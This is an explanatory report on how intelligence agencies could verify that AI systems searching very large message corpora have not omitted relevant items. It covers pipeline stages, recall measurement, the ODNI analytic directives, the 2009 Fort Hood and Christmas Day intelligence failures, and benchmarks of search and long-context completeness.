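# Verifying AI intelligence analyses of data sets too large for people to review

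## How AI systems produce intelligence from data no analyst can read in full

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects, work out what it means, and report their conclusions to decision-makers. They now collect far more intercepted messages, satellite images, captured files and public web pages than their staff could read. They therefore use AI systems to search, translate and summarise this material, and in a few cases to draft the report itself.

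An AI-generated intelligence report may contain a false statement or leave out something important. Omissions are harder to check, because a reader who doubts a statement can open its source but has no source to open for something the report left out. The problem of verifying these analyses is mostly how far anyone can establish that the system did not overlook an important item in data that no person will read in full.

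### From collection to assessment

In *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect information and to process and analyze it.

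Intelligence work runs through several stages. Officials set the questions. Collectors recruit sources, intercept communications and take images. Specialists then decrypt, transcribe and translate the material. An analyst searches the databases, reads the results, compares them with other sources and drafts a judgement. Colleagues review the draft, and the agency sends the finished assessment to its customers. Each stage passes on less than it received, so customers see only a small part of what was collected.

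### The steps of an AI pipeline

The rest of this report uses an invented example. An agency holds 10 million intercepted messages in several languages, which form the corpus, the whole body of material that the AI system has to analyse. An analyst asks whether a smuggling network is moving missile parts through a certain port. The system marks 500 messages as relevant and writes a report that cites 40 of them. Getting from the 10 million messages to the 40 cited takes six steps.

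The system first ingests the corpus by copying messages out of the collection systems, unpacking attachments, converting files to a common format and removing duplicates. This step loses any file that is damaged or in a format the software cannot open. Speech recognition then turns calls into text, character recognition does the same for scanned pages, and a translation model translates the text into the analyst's language. Errors in transcription or translation carry over into later steps. For example, if the transcription turns the name of the port into an ordinary noun, a later search for the port will miss that call.

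The third step is indexing. A keyword index records which messages contain which words, like the index of a book. For a semantic index, a model converts each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Retrieval, the fourth step, uses both indexes. The system turns the analyst's question into queries, ranks the messages by shared words or by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and passes on only the top of the ranking, perhaps a few thousand messages. Retrieval for a question about missile parts can therefore miss a smuggler's message that "the fruit comes Thursday", because the two share no words and little meaning.

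A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads the messages themselves only at the fifth step, when it marks those that bear on the question. Retrieval comes first because the corpus is so large. If the 10 million messages average 100 words, they total a billion words, and a model that accepts about 750,000 words at a time would need more than 1,300 passes to read them all for every new question. An agency with enough computing power could do this and would no longer lose messages in retrieval, but the model could still misjudge any of the 10 million messages.

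In the last step, synthesis, the model drafts an answer from the 500 marked messages, merging some and dropping others, and attaches citations to its statements. Newer systems, which developers call agents, repeat the last three steps in a loop. The model reads a first batch, writes new queries based on it, reads again, and stops when its instructions or its own output indicate that it has enough. This helps with code words, since one message may explain a term used in another. It also means that the model searches the corpus differently from one run to the next.

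### Measuring what the system found

Suppose we knew the truth about every message, which in practice nobody does, and 400 of the 500 marked messages were relevant to the question. Precision is the share of marked items that are relevant, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the system found, so computing it requires the total number of relevant messages in the corpus. Prevalence is that total as a share of the corpus. The table shows the measures for two different totals.

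| | 800 relevant messages in the corpus | 4,000 relevant messages in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages that the system marked | 400 | 400 |
| Relevant messages that it missed | 400 | 3,600 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 50% | 10% |
| Prevalence | 0.008% | 0.04% |

A small team could read all 500 marked messages within days and find that the precision was 80% in both columns. The team would still not know whether the system had missed 400 messages or 3,600.

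Overall accuracy, the share of messages the system sorted correctly, is misleading here. In the first column, the system wrongly marked 100 messages and missed 400. That is 500 errors out of 10 million messages, for an accuracy of 99.995%. A system that marked nothing would be 99.992% accurate. When relevant items are this rare, nearly every score that counts the irrelevant ones will look excellent.

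An analysis can contain errors of commission or omission. An error of commission is a false statement, such as dating a shipment to March when the date in the cited message is May. An error of omission leaves out something relevant, and in the example this can happen in two places. The system may mark a message but not use it, in which case the message is still in a list of 460 marked but uncited messages that a checker can read. Or the system may never mark the message, which leaves it among 9,999,500 unmarked messages with nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

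Omissions do the most harm to negative findings. If the report states that nobody in the network mentioned a second port, no citation can support the claim. Its only support is the search, so the claim is only as reliable as the search's recall.

### What agencies say they do now

It is hard to judge from outside how far agencies have adopted such pipelines, because official texts give little detail. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), announced an "aggressive data sprint" to make the agency's existing data easier to find, standardise it and integrate it. He promised "smart risks" with AI and added that "only people can decide which path to follow", but gave no figures on how well the tools perform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, says in *GEOINT Artificial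 Intelligence* that its Maven system helps locate objects across more images than before and directs analysts to unusual activity.

Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report. On 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he disclosed that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written "without human involvement", while SCSP's own summary of the event, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called it "AI-assisted".

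The wording matters for checking such a product. If a person chose the messages and a model wrote them up, a person made any omissions in the search, but if the model did both, nobody may have looked at what it set aside. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject, the data behind it or how the CIA checked it, so the cautious reading is that a machine generated the text and that people's role in the rest is unknown.

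The accounts agree more closely on the planned AI "coworkers". Ellis said the coworkers would be built into the agency's analytic platforms, help draft key judgements, and check drafts against the standards for analytic work, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". Defense One also reported that the tools would triage material and flag trends for people to review. Triage determines what people see, so analysts may do all the thinking and still be working from material a machine has selected. Semafor reported that the coworkers would arrive within two years. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

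The NGA has gone furthest in telling readers how a product was made. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that the agency puts AI-generated products in a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the template includes a matrix that separates machine analysis of the image from machine dissemination of the product. Whitworth said commanders and the president should know that no human hand had touched the product, so that they could ask further questions. The label makes the agency more candid about its use of AI. But as Whitworth describes it, the label covers who or what performed each step, so a reader would still have to ask how many objects the step failed to detect.

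At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued that the success of AI in analysis is best measured by scalability and completeness. Scale is easy to demonstrate, but SCSP records no proposal for measuring completeness.

### The human baseline: the messages before Fort Hood

Human reviewers did not achieve completeness, so it would be unfair to hold AI systems to that standard. On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and injured 42 others at Fort Hood, Texas. He had exchanged 18 messages with Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric under FBI investigation, and the FBI had acquired all of them. The FBI's director asked William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, to investigate, and the Webster Commission reported in 2012.

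The volume was modest by today's standards. emptywheel's *It's Not Just Whether Nidal Hasan's Emails Stuck Out* (2012), a blog post that gathers the commission's figures, describes two people in San Diego who spent about three hours of each working day, or 40%, reviewing communications tied to Aulaqi. Between March 2008 and November 2009, the San Diego team reviewed more than 29,000 intercepts. By the end they were reviewing about 1,525 a month, typically 70 to 75 a day and on some days over 130. The team's analyst called it a "crushing volume". Hasan's correspondence made up about one item in 1,600.

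The reviewers noticed that the sender of the first two messages appeared to be a US officer, and they sent a lead to FBI headquarters and the Washington field office. Five months later, according to the Webster Commission, the Washington office searched some FBI and Defense Department databases, looked at a limited set of Army personnel records, and concluded that Hasan was not involved in terrorist activities. By then, the San Diego office had reviewed fourteen more messages from Hasan and two from Aulaqi. It told Washington that the assessment was inadequate, but neither office took further action.

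Part of the failure was in the search for messages. A government lawyer told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2015 that the people who assessed Hasan had not identified several of his messages with Aulaqi, although the government already had them. emptywheel's *The Webster Report Recommendations and FBI’s Federated Back Door Searches* quotes the lawyer, who traced the FBI's federated searches, in which one query runs across several databases, to the commission's recommendations. Better search tools would have addressed the unidentified messages, but they would have done less about the two offices' failure to act even after San Diego had read the later ones.

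Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, had also been in contact with Aulaqi before the Fort Hood attack, and those contacts drew no attention either, as emptywheel points out. Investigators learned of both omissions because the attack and the attempted bombing sent them back to the files. The case shows that careful people can miss important intercepts even when the volume is manageable. It gives no recall figure for human review, because nobody knows as much about the intercepts that no visible event followed.

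At San Diego's final pace, the same two reviewers would need about 546 years to read the 10 million messages in the invented case. Even if they did nothing else all day, they would need more than two centuries. An agency with that many messages cannot replace machine search with careful human reading, but it can decide whether someone checks the search.

### What the US standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for all their analytic products in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later technical amendments concern annual training and the office of the ombuds, who hears complaints about bias. The directive comes closest to requiring completeness in the clause that analysis "should be informed by all relevant information available". It also directs agencies to identify and address "critical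 information gaps" by working with collectors and data providers on access and collection. That remedy suits information an agency lacks, but not a message that sits unread in its own database.

ODNI is more exacting about sources and uncertainty. Products should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and should acknowledge significant contrary information. Analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%), and must distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for the judgement. They should also name the causes of uncertainty, such as the amount of information and gaps in knowledge. An analyst could use these clauses to disclose that a machine had searched 10 million messages with unknown recall, but nothing requires the analyst to find out what the recall was.

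Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs citations and discourages any record of the search. An analyst must cite a source when the text refers to it directly or when a specific part of the analysis depends on it, while "avoiding exhaustive source listings". Additional references are optional, and analysts may not append them "solely to delineate the overall scope of analytic inquiry". A source summary statement, which covers the strengths and weaknesses of the source base as a whole, is "strongly encouraged" but not required. In the invented case, a report that fully met the directive would document the 40 cited messages but could omit the other 460 and the remaining 9,999,500. The rule made sense for human authors, who might otherwise have padded their notes to look thorough. A December 2024 standard, reported by Federal News Network, covers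 how to cite public and commercial data, including AI-based services.

A separate directive has covered AI since January 2025. Under Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agency staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject what a system produces. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also be able to trace data from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable", must audit their AI systems periodically, and, where relevant, must design them so that staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206.

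Under these provisions, analysis should draw on all relevant information, and agencies must audit the system that selects it. ODNI does not specify what the audit must cover, set a threshold for missed items, or require agencies to report them to the reader. The provisions could be read as a duty of completeness, since an audit "for performance" could well include a test of recall, the share of relevant items the system finds. But an agency that tested only the accuracy of its summaries would appear to comply.

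In July 2026, ODNI's archived list *Intelligence Community Directives* still included all three directives, with a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with executive direction. ODNI is also developing a framework to speed up AI adoption across the agencies, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), and outside writers have proposed reforms to the analytic standards. The directives currently require analysts to draw on all relevant information available, but do not require anyone to prove that they did.

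## What it means to have considered all relevant information

An agency can show that an analysis considered all relevant information only if "considered" and "relevant" have testable meanings. ODNI's directives define neither word. In the invented case, the agency could claim to have considered all 10 million messages because the system indexed them, a few thousand because the model read them, or 40 because the report cites them.

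### Seven stages between an event and a report

A relevant item has to pass seven stages to reach the reader of a report, and it can drop out at any of them.

| Stage | An item has passed this stage if | Example of an item that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | the agency or one of its partners captured it | The smugglers agreed the date face to face |
| Held | it is in a store that the system can search and has permission to search | The message sits in another office's database |
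| Ingested in readable form | the index contains a version from which a competent reader could still see its bearing on the question | The transcription garbled the name of the port |
| Retrieved | a query ranked it high enough to pass it to the model | The message shares no words with any query |
| Read | the model received all of it and recognised that it bears on the question | The model took a coded message for small talk |
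| Used | the report would have differed had the item differed | The model drafted its answer from other messages |
| Reported | a reader can learn from the report what the item contributed | The item lowered the stated confidence, but the report does not explain why |

Two of these definitions are stricter than a software log's. A log may count a message as ingested once the software has stored some text for it, even if the text is nonsense, and as read once the model has received it, even if the model misunderstood it. Legible text can also be hard to understand. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) reports that FBI linguists had this difficulty with intercepted telephone calls because people who suspect surveillance use coded words and hints.

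When people did all the reading, much of the loss occurred because agencies held items that no one read. According to Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*, a 2009 audit by the same inspector general found that the FBI had not reviewed 31% of the electronic files it collected in counterterrorism, counterintelligence and criminal investigations from 2006 to 2008, or 25% of its audio files over a somewhat longer period. The Benton Institute's *FBI Slow to Review Intercepted Communications* reports the audit's warning that the bureau might fail to detect important information "in its possession". The FBI replied that it was reducing the backlog and looking for more linguists. Software that transcribes and translates every file could clear such a backlog. The agency could then truthfully state that its system had processed everything it held, but readers could not tell from that statement which files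 had been retrieved, read or used.

### How losses multiply

Suppose that 95% of the relevant messages an agency holds survive ingestion. Queries retrieve 90% of those, the model recognises 80% of the relevant messages it receives, and 80% of the messages it recognises affect the report. Of every 1,000 relevant messages, 950 are then readable, 855 reach the model, 684 get a mark and 547 affect the report:

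0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.547, or about 55%.

These rates are invented, and later sections give measured losses in retrieval and reading. Together the four stages lose almost half of the relevant material, although none of the rates would look alarming on its own. Ingesting every message perfectly would raise the overall share only to about 58%, while raising one of the 80% stages to 90% would bring it to about 62%. The overall share cannot exceed the rate at the weakest stage.

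The multiplication is exact only if each rate describes the items that reached that stage. An agency that tests each component separately can easily get this wrong. For example, suppose a fifth of the relevant messages are in code, and both the search and the model fail on all of them. Tested separately on all the relevant messages, each component scores 80%, which multiplies to 64%. But 80% of the messages actually get through both, because the search has already missed every message the model would have misread. If the search instead failed on the coded fifth and the model on a different fifth, only 60% would get through. Separate scores therefore cannot replace a test that follows the same items through the whole system.

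### Material that never reaches the search

HaystackID openly describes losses at ingestion in its case study *Identifying the “Strike Zone” for Generative AI-Based Document Review* (2025). The company reviews documents for lawsuits and sells a service built on the AI system it was testing. It drew a representative sample of about 30,000 documents from a case of about 120,000 that people had already reviewed, then ran the sample through the system to see whether it would pick out the same relevant documents.

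Before the main test, HaystackID removed the files that the system handled badly. The model could take in about 48,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once and needed a third of that space for its instructions and answer, so the company excluded files larger than 96 kilobytes. It also excluded documents that contained less than a sentence of text or only numbers, and highly structured files such as logs and automated messages. On the remaining documents, about 26,000, the system's recall was 90.92%, measured against the earlier human review.

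That recall figure does not cover the roughly 4,000 files that HaystackID removed, and the case study does not state how many of them were relevant. If about 40% were relevant, as in the rest of the sample, recall over the original sample would be about 79%. It would be about 66% if all of them were relevant and 91% if none were. HaystackID acknowledges that the human answer key also contained errors, so the 91% measures only agreement with the earlier reviewers.

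The upper size limit is less of a concern now that models accept far longer documents. The other exclusions would do more damage in intelligence work. In the smuggling case, they would exclude a message reading "Thursday, same place", a list of container numbers and a log of calls between two phones. Leaving such files out of the AI search does no harm if people or other software examine them, but an agency then has to state which files each recall figure covers.

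Better searching cannot find information that the agency never collected. The single-author preprint *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) measured this limit for situation reports, the dated updates that humanitarian organisations issue during a disaster. Kumar had AI models write reports on five disasters from English-language tweets and compared 261 of them with 121 professional reports. Other models scored how fully each report covered 15 topics, such as casualties, funding and access. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, the best-scoring group of AI reports averaged 0.827 out of 1, and the professional reports averaged 0.821. The difference was statistically negligible, and the professional reports scored higher when three other models did the scoring.

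The AI reports did far worse on figures. They reproduced 11.0% of the numbers in official reports published the same day for Cyclone Idai, 5.4% for Hurricane Irma and 8.9% for Hurricane Maria. Most of the official numbers were not in the tweets. Software found exact matches in the day's tweets for only 14 to 20% of them, and many of those matches were coincidences. Kumar checked 25 matches by hand, and only 4 referred to the same thing. Of 50 numbers for which the software found no match, 45 were in fact absent. But 85 to 90% of the numbers in the AI reports did appear in the tweets, so the models were mostly repeating figures from their input.

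Collection does not explain the whole shortfall. Each model read at most 400 of each day's tweets, but Kumar searched all of that day's tweets for the official figures, so the software's sample may have left some figures out. The tweets came from a labelled set of about 77,000, selected from about 24 million, so the result describes that set and not everything people posted. Kumar approved the list of topics and was the only person who checked the models' topic scores. The comparison of figures is the stronger part of the study because it does not depend on either of those judgments.

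Kumar's results also show that a report can cover the expected topics without including all the relevant information. Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues (2025), in *ELEVATE-GenAI*, a reporting guideline for health-economics research that uses language models, distinguish comprehensiveness from accuracy. A review of medical trials can describe every trial it includes correctly and still omit a pivotal one. They consider the standards for checking comprehensiveness mature, since researchers can compare a review with guidelines, benchmark publications and earlier submissions. An analyst studying a smuggling network seldom has similar references, and may instead check whether the report has something under every expected heading. Kumar's AI reports did well on that test while missing most of the official figures.

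### When an item counts as used

The definition in the table is counterfactual, meaning that whether a system used an item depends on what would have happened if the item had been different. For example, a system used a message that puts a shipment on Thursday if the report's findings, level of confidence or caveats would have changed had the message said Friday. Citations do not settle whether a system used an item, because a model can cite a message that had no effect on its answer and can be made more cautious by a message it does not cite.

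A change of wording alone does not count, because language models can give different answers to identical input. HaystackID ran the same prompts five times on the same 500 documents and found that recall had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Applying the definition therefore requires comparing several runs with the original item against several with the altered one. Tests that remove an item and rerun the system are a practical version of this comparison, but they have their own limits.

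Removing a message to see whether the report changes can mislead when the corpus contains duplicates. If there are two copies of the Thursday message, removing either one leaves the report the same, so each looks unused. Removing both would reveal that the report depended on them. If two people independently mention a Thursday shipment, however, the second message should raise confidence in the first. If removing it leaves the stated confidence unchanged, the system has probably treated corroboration as repetition. Even an exact copy can carry information of its own. If a smuggler forwarded the message to a customs officer, the forwarding may matter more than the text, and software that deletes duplicates at ingestion may delete the evidence of it.

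A system can consider an item and rightly give it no weight. Suppose an informant known for inventing stories writes that the smugglers have cancelled the shipment. A careful analyst would reject the message, and removing it would change nothing. The analyst has still considered it, and would have reached a different conclusion if a reliable source had sent the same words. If the search had missed the message, nobody would have considered it, and a better source would have made no difference.

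"Considered" is a weaker condition than "used". The system considered an item if some realistic change to the item would have changed the report, not counting changes that make the item easier to find. Without that exception, every message in the index would count as considered, because adding the words "missile parts" to any of them would have made the search find it. Whether an item counts as considered also depends on which changes a checker tries, so a finding that the system considered an item should state which change altered the report.

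Other items matter only in combination. For example, one message says that the fruit comes Thursday, and another explains that "fruit" means gyroscopes. If the system connects them, removing either one changes the report, so both count as used. If the system never finds the explanation, removing the first message changes nothing, and a person reading it alone would agree that it was irrelevant. Checking items one at a time therefore cannot reveal the omission. Checking every combination is infeasible, since 10 million messages form about 50 trillion pairs, and even the 500 marked messages form 124,750 pairs.

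### Relevance and the Christmas Day plot

The US government had this problem with combinations before Abdulmutallab tried to bomb a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. PBS's *Wednesday's Headlines* cites a New York Times account, based on two officials, that the government already had intelligence from Yemen in which leaders of al-Qaida's branch there discussed preparing "a Nigerian" for an attack. The intelligence did not include his name. On 18 November, Abdulmutallab's father had told US embassy officers in Nigeria that he feared extremists were influencing his son, who planned to travel to Yemen.

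The White House (2010) concluded in its review of the plot that the father's information "alone could not predict" his son's part in the attack, but that analysts could have linked it to earlier fragments. Blair and Leiter (2010) told a Senate committee in *Intelligence Reform* that the agencies had "a partial name, an indication of a Nigerian" and that nobody had connected these with the father's warning. Dennis Blair was the Director of National Intelligence, and Michael Leiter ran the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Congress had created to bring all terrorism intelligence together.

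The NCTC entered Abdulmutallab in its database of known and suspected terrorists, but the information in the embassy's cable fell short of the standard for the watchlist that agencies use to screen travellers. The NCTC's watchlisting office did not look for more information. Its usual practice was to process what it received without further research. An AI system that judges each message separately and sets aside those below a threshold could fail in the same way.

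The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure, many of which fit the stages in the table. The National Security Agency did not pursue some opportunities to collect information. The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack, and a wrongly configured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from seeing reports in the bureau's own systems. One CIA office did not search the databases that held related reports, while another ran a limited name search that missed the important ones. A misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name led the State Department to believe at first that he had no valid visa. The committee thought a search by passport number, or one allowing for inexact spellings, would probably have found the visa. Analysts at the CIA and the NCTC also did not connect reports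 they could open.

Officials disagreed about which of these failures mattered most. The White House, Blair and Leiter said that the agencies had shared the information but failed to connect it. Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, objected that some of the systemic errors repeated those found after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee's findings partly support them, since better circulation would have given other analysts a chance to make the connection. But the senators also wrote that the CIA and the NCTC each had access to all the relevant reporting.

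According to the Senate committee, analysts failed to recognise and collate the reports that mentioned Abdulmutallab partly because they were concentrating on attacks that al-Qaida's Yemen branch might carry out inside Yemen. Blair and Leiter said that the agencies had also noted the possibility of an attack on the United States increasingly often that autumn. Written assessments had mentioned it, but the agencies had not put more resources into pursuing it.

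Probability theory gives a more exact definition of relevance. Let H1 and H2 be two hypotheses, K everything the analyst already knows, and E the new item. The item is relevant to the choice between the hypotheses if it is more likely under one than under the other, given what is already known:

P(E | H1, K) ≠ P(E | H2, K).

Combinations matter because the relevance of a message depends on the background knowledge K. "The fruit comes Thursday" favours neither smuggling nor the fruit trade until K includes the message that explains the code. Relevance depends just as much on the choice of hypotheses. An analyst deciding between two possible targets inside Yemen would find the father's warning about equally likely in either case and could reasonably set it aside. The warning becomes relevant once the analyst adds the hypothesis that the group is sending someone to the United States.

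Taken literally, this definition would include far too much, because almost any item is slightly more likely under one hypothesis than another. Analysts need a threshold, and a low one would leave them with a great deal to review. Blair and Leiter said that the NCTC received thousands of pieces of intelligence a day, reviewed thousands of names, and added more than 350 people a day to the watchlist, nearly all on much stronger evidence than it had on Abdulmutallab. The Senate committee acknowledged that hindsight had helped it pick out the reports that mattered. It is much easier to show after the attack that those reports were relevant than to write a rule beforehand that would select them without also selecting thousands of others.

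The US analytic standards offer a starting point. ODNI requires analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses and, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would change their judgements if detected. An agency could list the hypotheses and indicators before the search, have the system look for evidence bearing on each hypothesis, and search the set-aside items again whenever the agency adds a hypothesis or learns a code word. Relevance would still depend on the lists, but a reviewer could read them and notice a missing hypothesis.

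### Which meanings of "all relevant" anyone can test

If "all relevant information" means everything in the world that bears on the question, no test confined to the corpus can confirm that an analysis considered it all. Kumar could measure the shortfall because humanitarian organisations published official figures on the same day. An intelligence agency usually gets a comparable reference only after the event, if at all.

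An agency can check most directly whether it has ingested everything it holds. It can count the files in each source system, compare the totals with the index, list every file that failed, and open a sample of the rest to see whether the text is readable.

The agency can also test whether the system found every item in a named corpus that bears on the question. It must first write down the question, the hypotheses and the rules for judging relevance, and have people apply those rules to items one at a time. Recall, the share of relevant items that the system found, is then well defined, and random sampling can estimate it within a margin of error, although reviewers may still disagree about borderline messages. The agency can also test whether the system used a particular item if it can rerun the system with that item altered.

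No comparable estimate exists for combinations of items, or for hypotheses nobody has proposed. Reviewers who judge messages one at a time will set aside the same fragments the system did, so those fragments will count as correctly excluded. An agency can run a system on the 2009 files to see whether it links the father's warning to the unnamed Nigerian. Success would show that the system can make one connection that people missed, in a case where the testers already knew the answer.

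## How much current AI systems miss when the full answer is known

Researchers can count what an AI system misses by setting tasks whose full answer they already know. An agency cannot do this with its own data because it has no complete list of the relevant messages. The researchers' experiments test whether AI systems can find every item, use what they find, account for everything in a long text and notice what is missing.

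### Searching for complete lists

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 research questions for AI agents that search the web. Many ask for every item that meets certain conditions. One asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the question-writer's answer. The team then compared the results, corrected errors and dropped ambiguous questions.

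Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent answered 66% of the questions exactly right, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro answered 65% exactly right. Another 10% of the Google agent's answers and 8% of GPT-5 Pro's included every correct item but also some wrong ones. The remaining 24% and 27%, respectively, lacked at least one correct item. Both systems date from 2025. The small difference between these two leading systems means little, because the benchmark comes from Google and a Google model graded the answers.

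Their headline scores are higher, at 82% and 79%, but these are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number. A system that found 80 of 100 relevant messages and marked no irrelevant ones would have an F1 of 89% despite missing a fifth of the relevant messages. An agency worried about omissions should therefore ask for recall separately.

Agents often found most of the items on a list but missed the obscure ones. In other cases they found every item but kept adding wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute both errors to the difficulty of deciding when to stop, since it is hard to determine whether any items remain when a search finds no more. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, could not open it, and stopped. Google's agent found the same data, went on to other sources and gave a partly correct answer. GPT-5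 Pro did worse, but it reported that the file would not open, so a reader would know that something was missing.

The share of fully correct answers from Google's agent rose from 67% with one run to 86% with eight. If a question counted as solved whenever any of the eight runs was right, an agency could not get the same gain, because without an answer key it would not know which run was correct. But the result shows that a single run often fails where another run of the same system succeeds.

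Agents miss far more when no official table contains the answer. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models. Annotators extracted the papers that each survey's authors had sorted into categories, 3,815 in all and 53 per survey on average. The researchers gave seven commercial research agents each survey's topic and counted how many of these papers they found. OpenAI's agent, built on o3, had the highest recall, at 20.92%. Google's agent found 15.23%, xAI's Grok 12.82%, and the other four less than 7%. The 20.92% may be a little high, since o3 averaged 17.76% over three runs.

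Zhang and colleagues later ran the test on three newer agents. The table compares them with o3.

| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (original test) | 35.4 | 20.92% | 29.29% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.2 | 20.89% | 18.71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 23.75% | 13.73% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171.0 | 25.14% | 8.00% |

Qwen3.8-Max listed almost five times as many papers as o3 but found only about two more of the 53. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newer agents because they were given a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title, were told not to copy existing surveys, and scored zero for any run that failed.

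The researchers took these precautions because an agent that finds the survey can copy its references. In the original test, agents retrieved the source survey 119 times. An older Qwen agent accounted for 77 of those cases but found only 4.35% of the papers. It made little use of the surveys, even though they contained the answer, and may have listed them without opening them.

### Evidence that a system retrieves but does not use

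Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, call this the retrieval-utilisation gap. Let R be the event that the search fetches a passage sufficient to answer the question, and U the event that the model uses it correctly. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = P(R) × P(U | R),

where P(U | R) is the probability that the model uses the passage, given that the search fetched it. As with the stages of the pipeline, the rates multiply, so even a perfect search could not raise accuracy above P(U | R).

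The equation assumes that a model never answers correctly from memory or by luck. This assumption is doubtful for general-knowledge questions but more reasonable for intercepted messages, which are unlikely to have been in a public model's training data.

Lu and colleagues isolated the second factor by placing the necessary evidence in the model's input and varying the amount of irrelevant text around it. Accuracy fell as the irrelevant text increased. The search could not have caused the drop, because the input always contained the evidence. They write that even frontier models such as GPT-5 often fail in this way, but they do not quantify the gap.

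The proposed remedy adds a small trained component that predicts where the useful passages begin and end. A program then copies those passages word for word and gives the main model nothing else. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, average accuracy across six sets of questions rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. Two of the six sets had also supplied training data for the new component, but the average on the other four still rose from about 21% to 34%, so the gain does not come only from question sets used in training.

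An agency that used this method to prevent omissions would add another stage at which material can be lost, because the main model never receives a passage that the component fails to select. The agency would have to measure the component's recall as well as the accuracy of the final answers.

Lu and colleagues also offer a simple model of why irrelevant text does harm. If a search returns N passages, only one of which holds the evidence, and the AI can attend properly to only T of them, its chance of attending to the right one is about T/N. That chance approaches zero as N grows. With T = 10 and N = 1,000, it would be 1%.

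### Finding one sentence and accounting for all of them

Models do much better than this formula predicts when the passage stands out. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, testers insert an odd sentence into a long text and ask the model to find it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as essentially solved even for very long texts.

Such a sentence is easy to find because it differs from its surroundings and often shares words with the question, whereas a relevant intercept may look much like thousands of irrelevant ones. The model can also stop once it finds the sentence. To account for every relevant item, it has to judge each one correctly, keep track of those judgments and continue to the end.

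A model that misses few messages can still be unlikely to find them all. Suppose it recognises each relevant message with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If there are 40 such messages, it has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of finding every one. At 99% per message, it would find an average of 792 of the 800 relevant messages in the smuggling case, but its chance of finding all 800 would be about 1 in 3,100. Missing eight messages would do little harm if they repeated what the others said, but a great deal of harm if one of them named the second port.

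In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of accounting. They filled a model's input with short texts such as phone messages, app reviews and headlines, each with a date and a user number. They then asked questions about the whole collection, such as which category was most common or whether one became more frequent after a certain date. The correct answers came from category labels supplied with the texts but hidden from the model. To remove mislabelled texts, the researchers discarded any text that two models both classified differently from its label. This removed less than 1% of each set.

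The table gives average scores out of 100 for inputs of different lengths.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

These scores do not measure recall. On counting questions, an answer off by one earns 0.75 points and an answer off by five earns about 0.24. Most other questions require an exact answer. The newest frontier models tested, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, so current models may do better.

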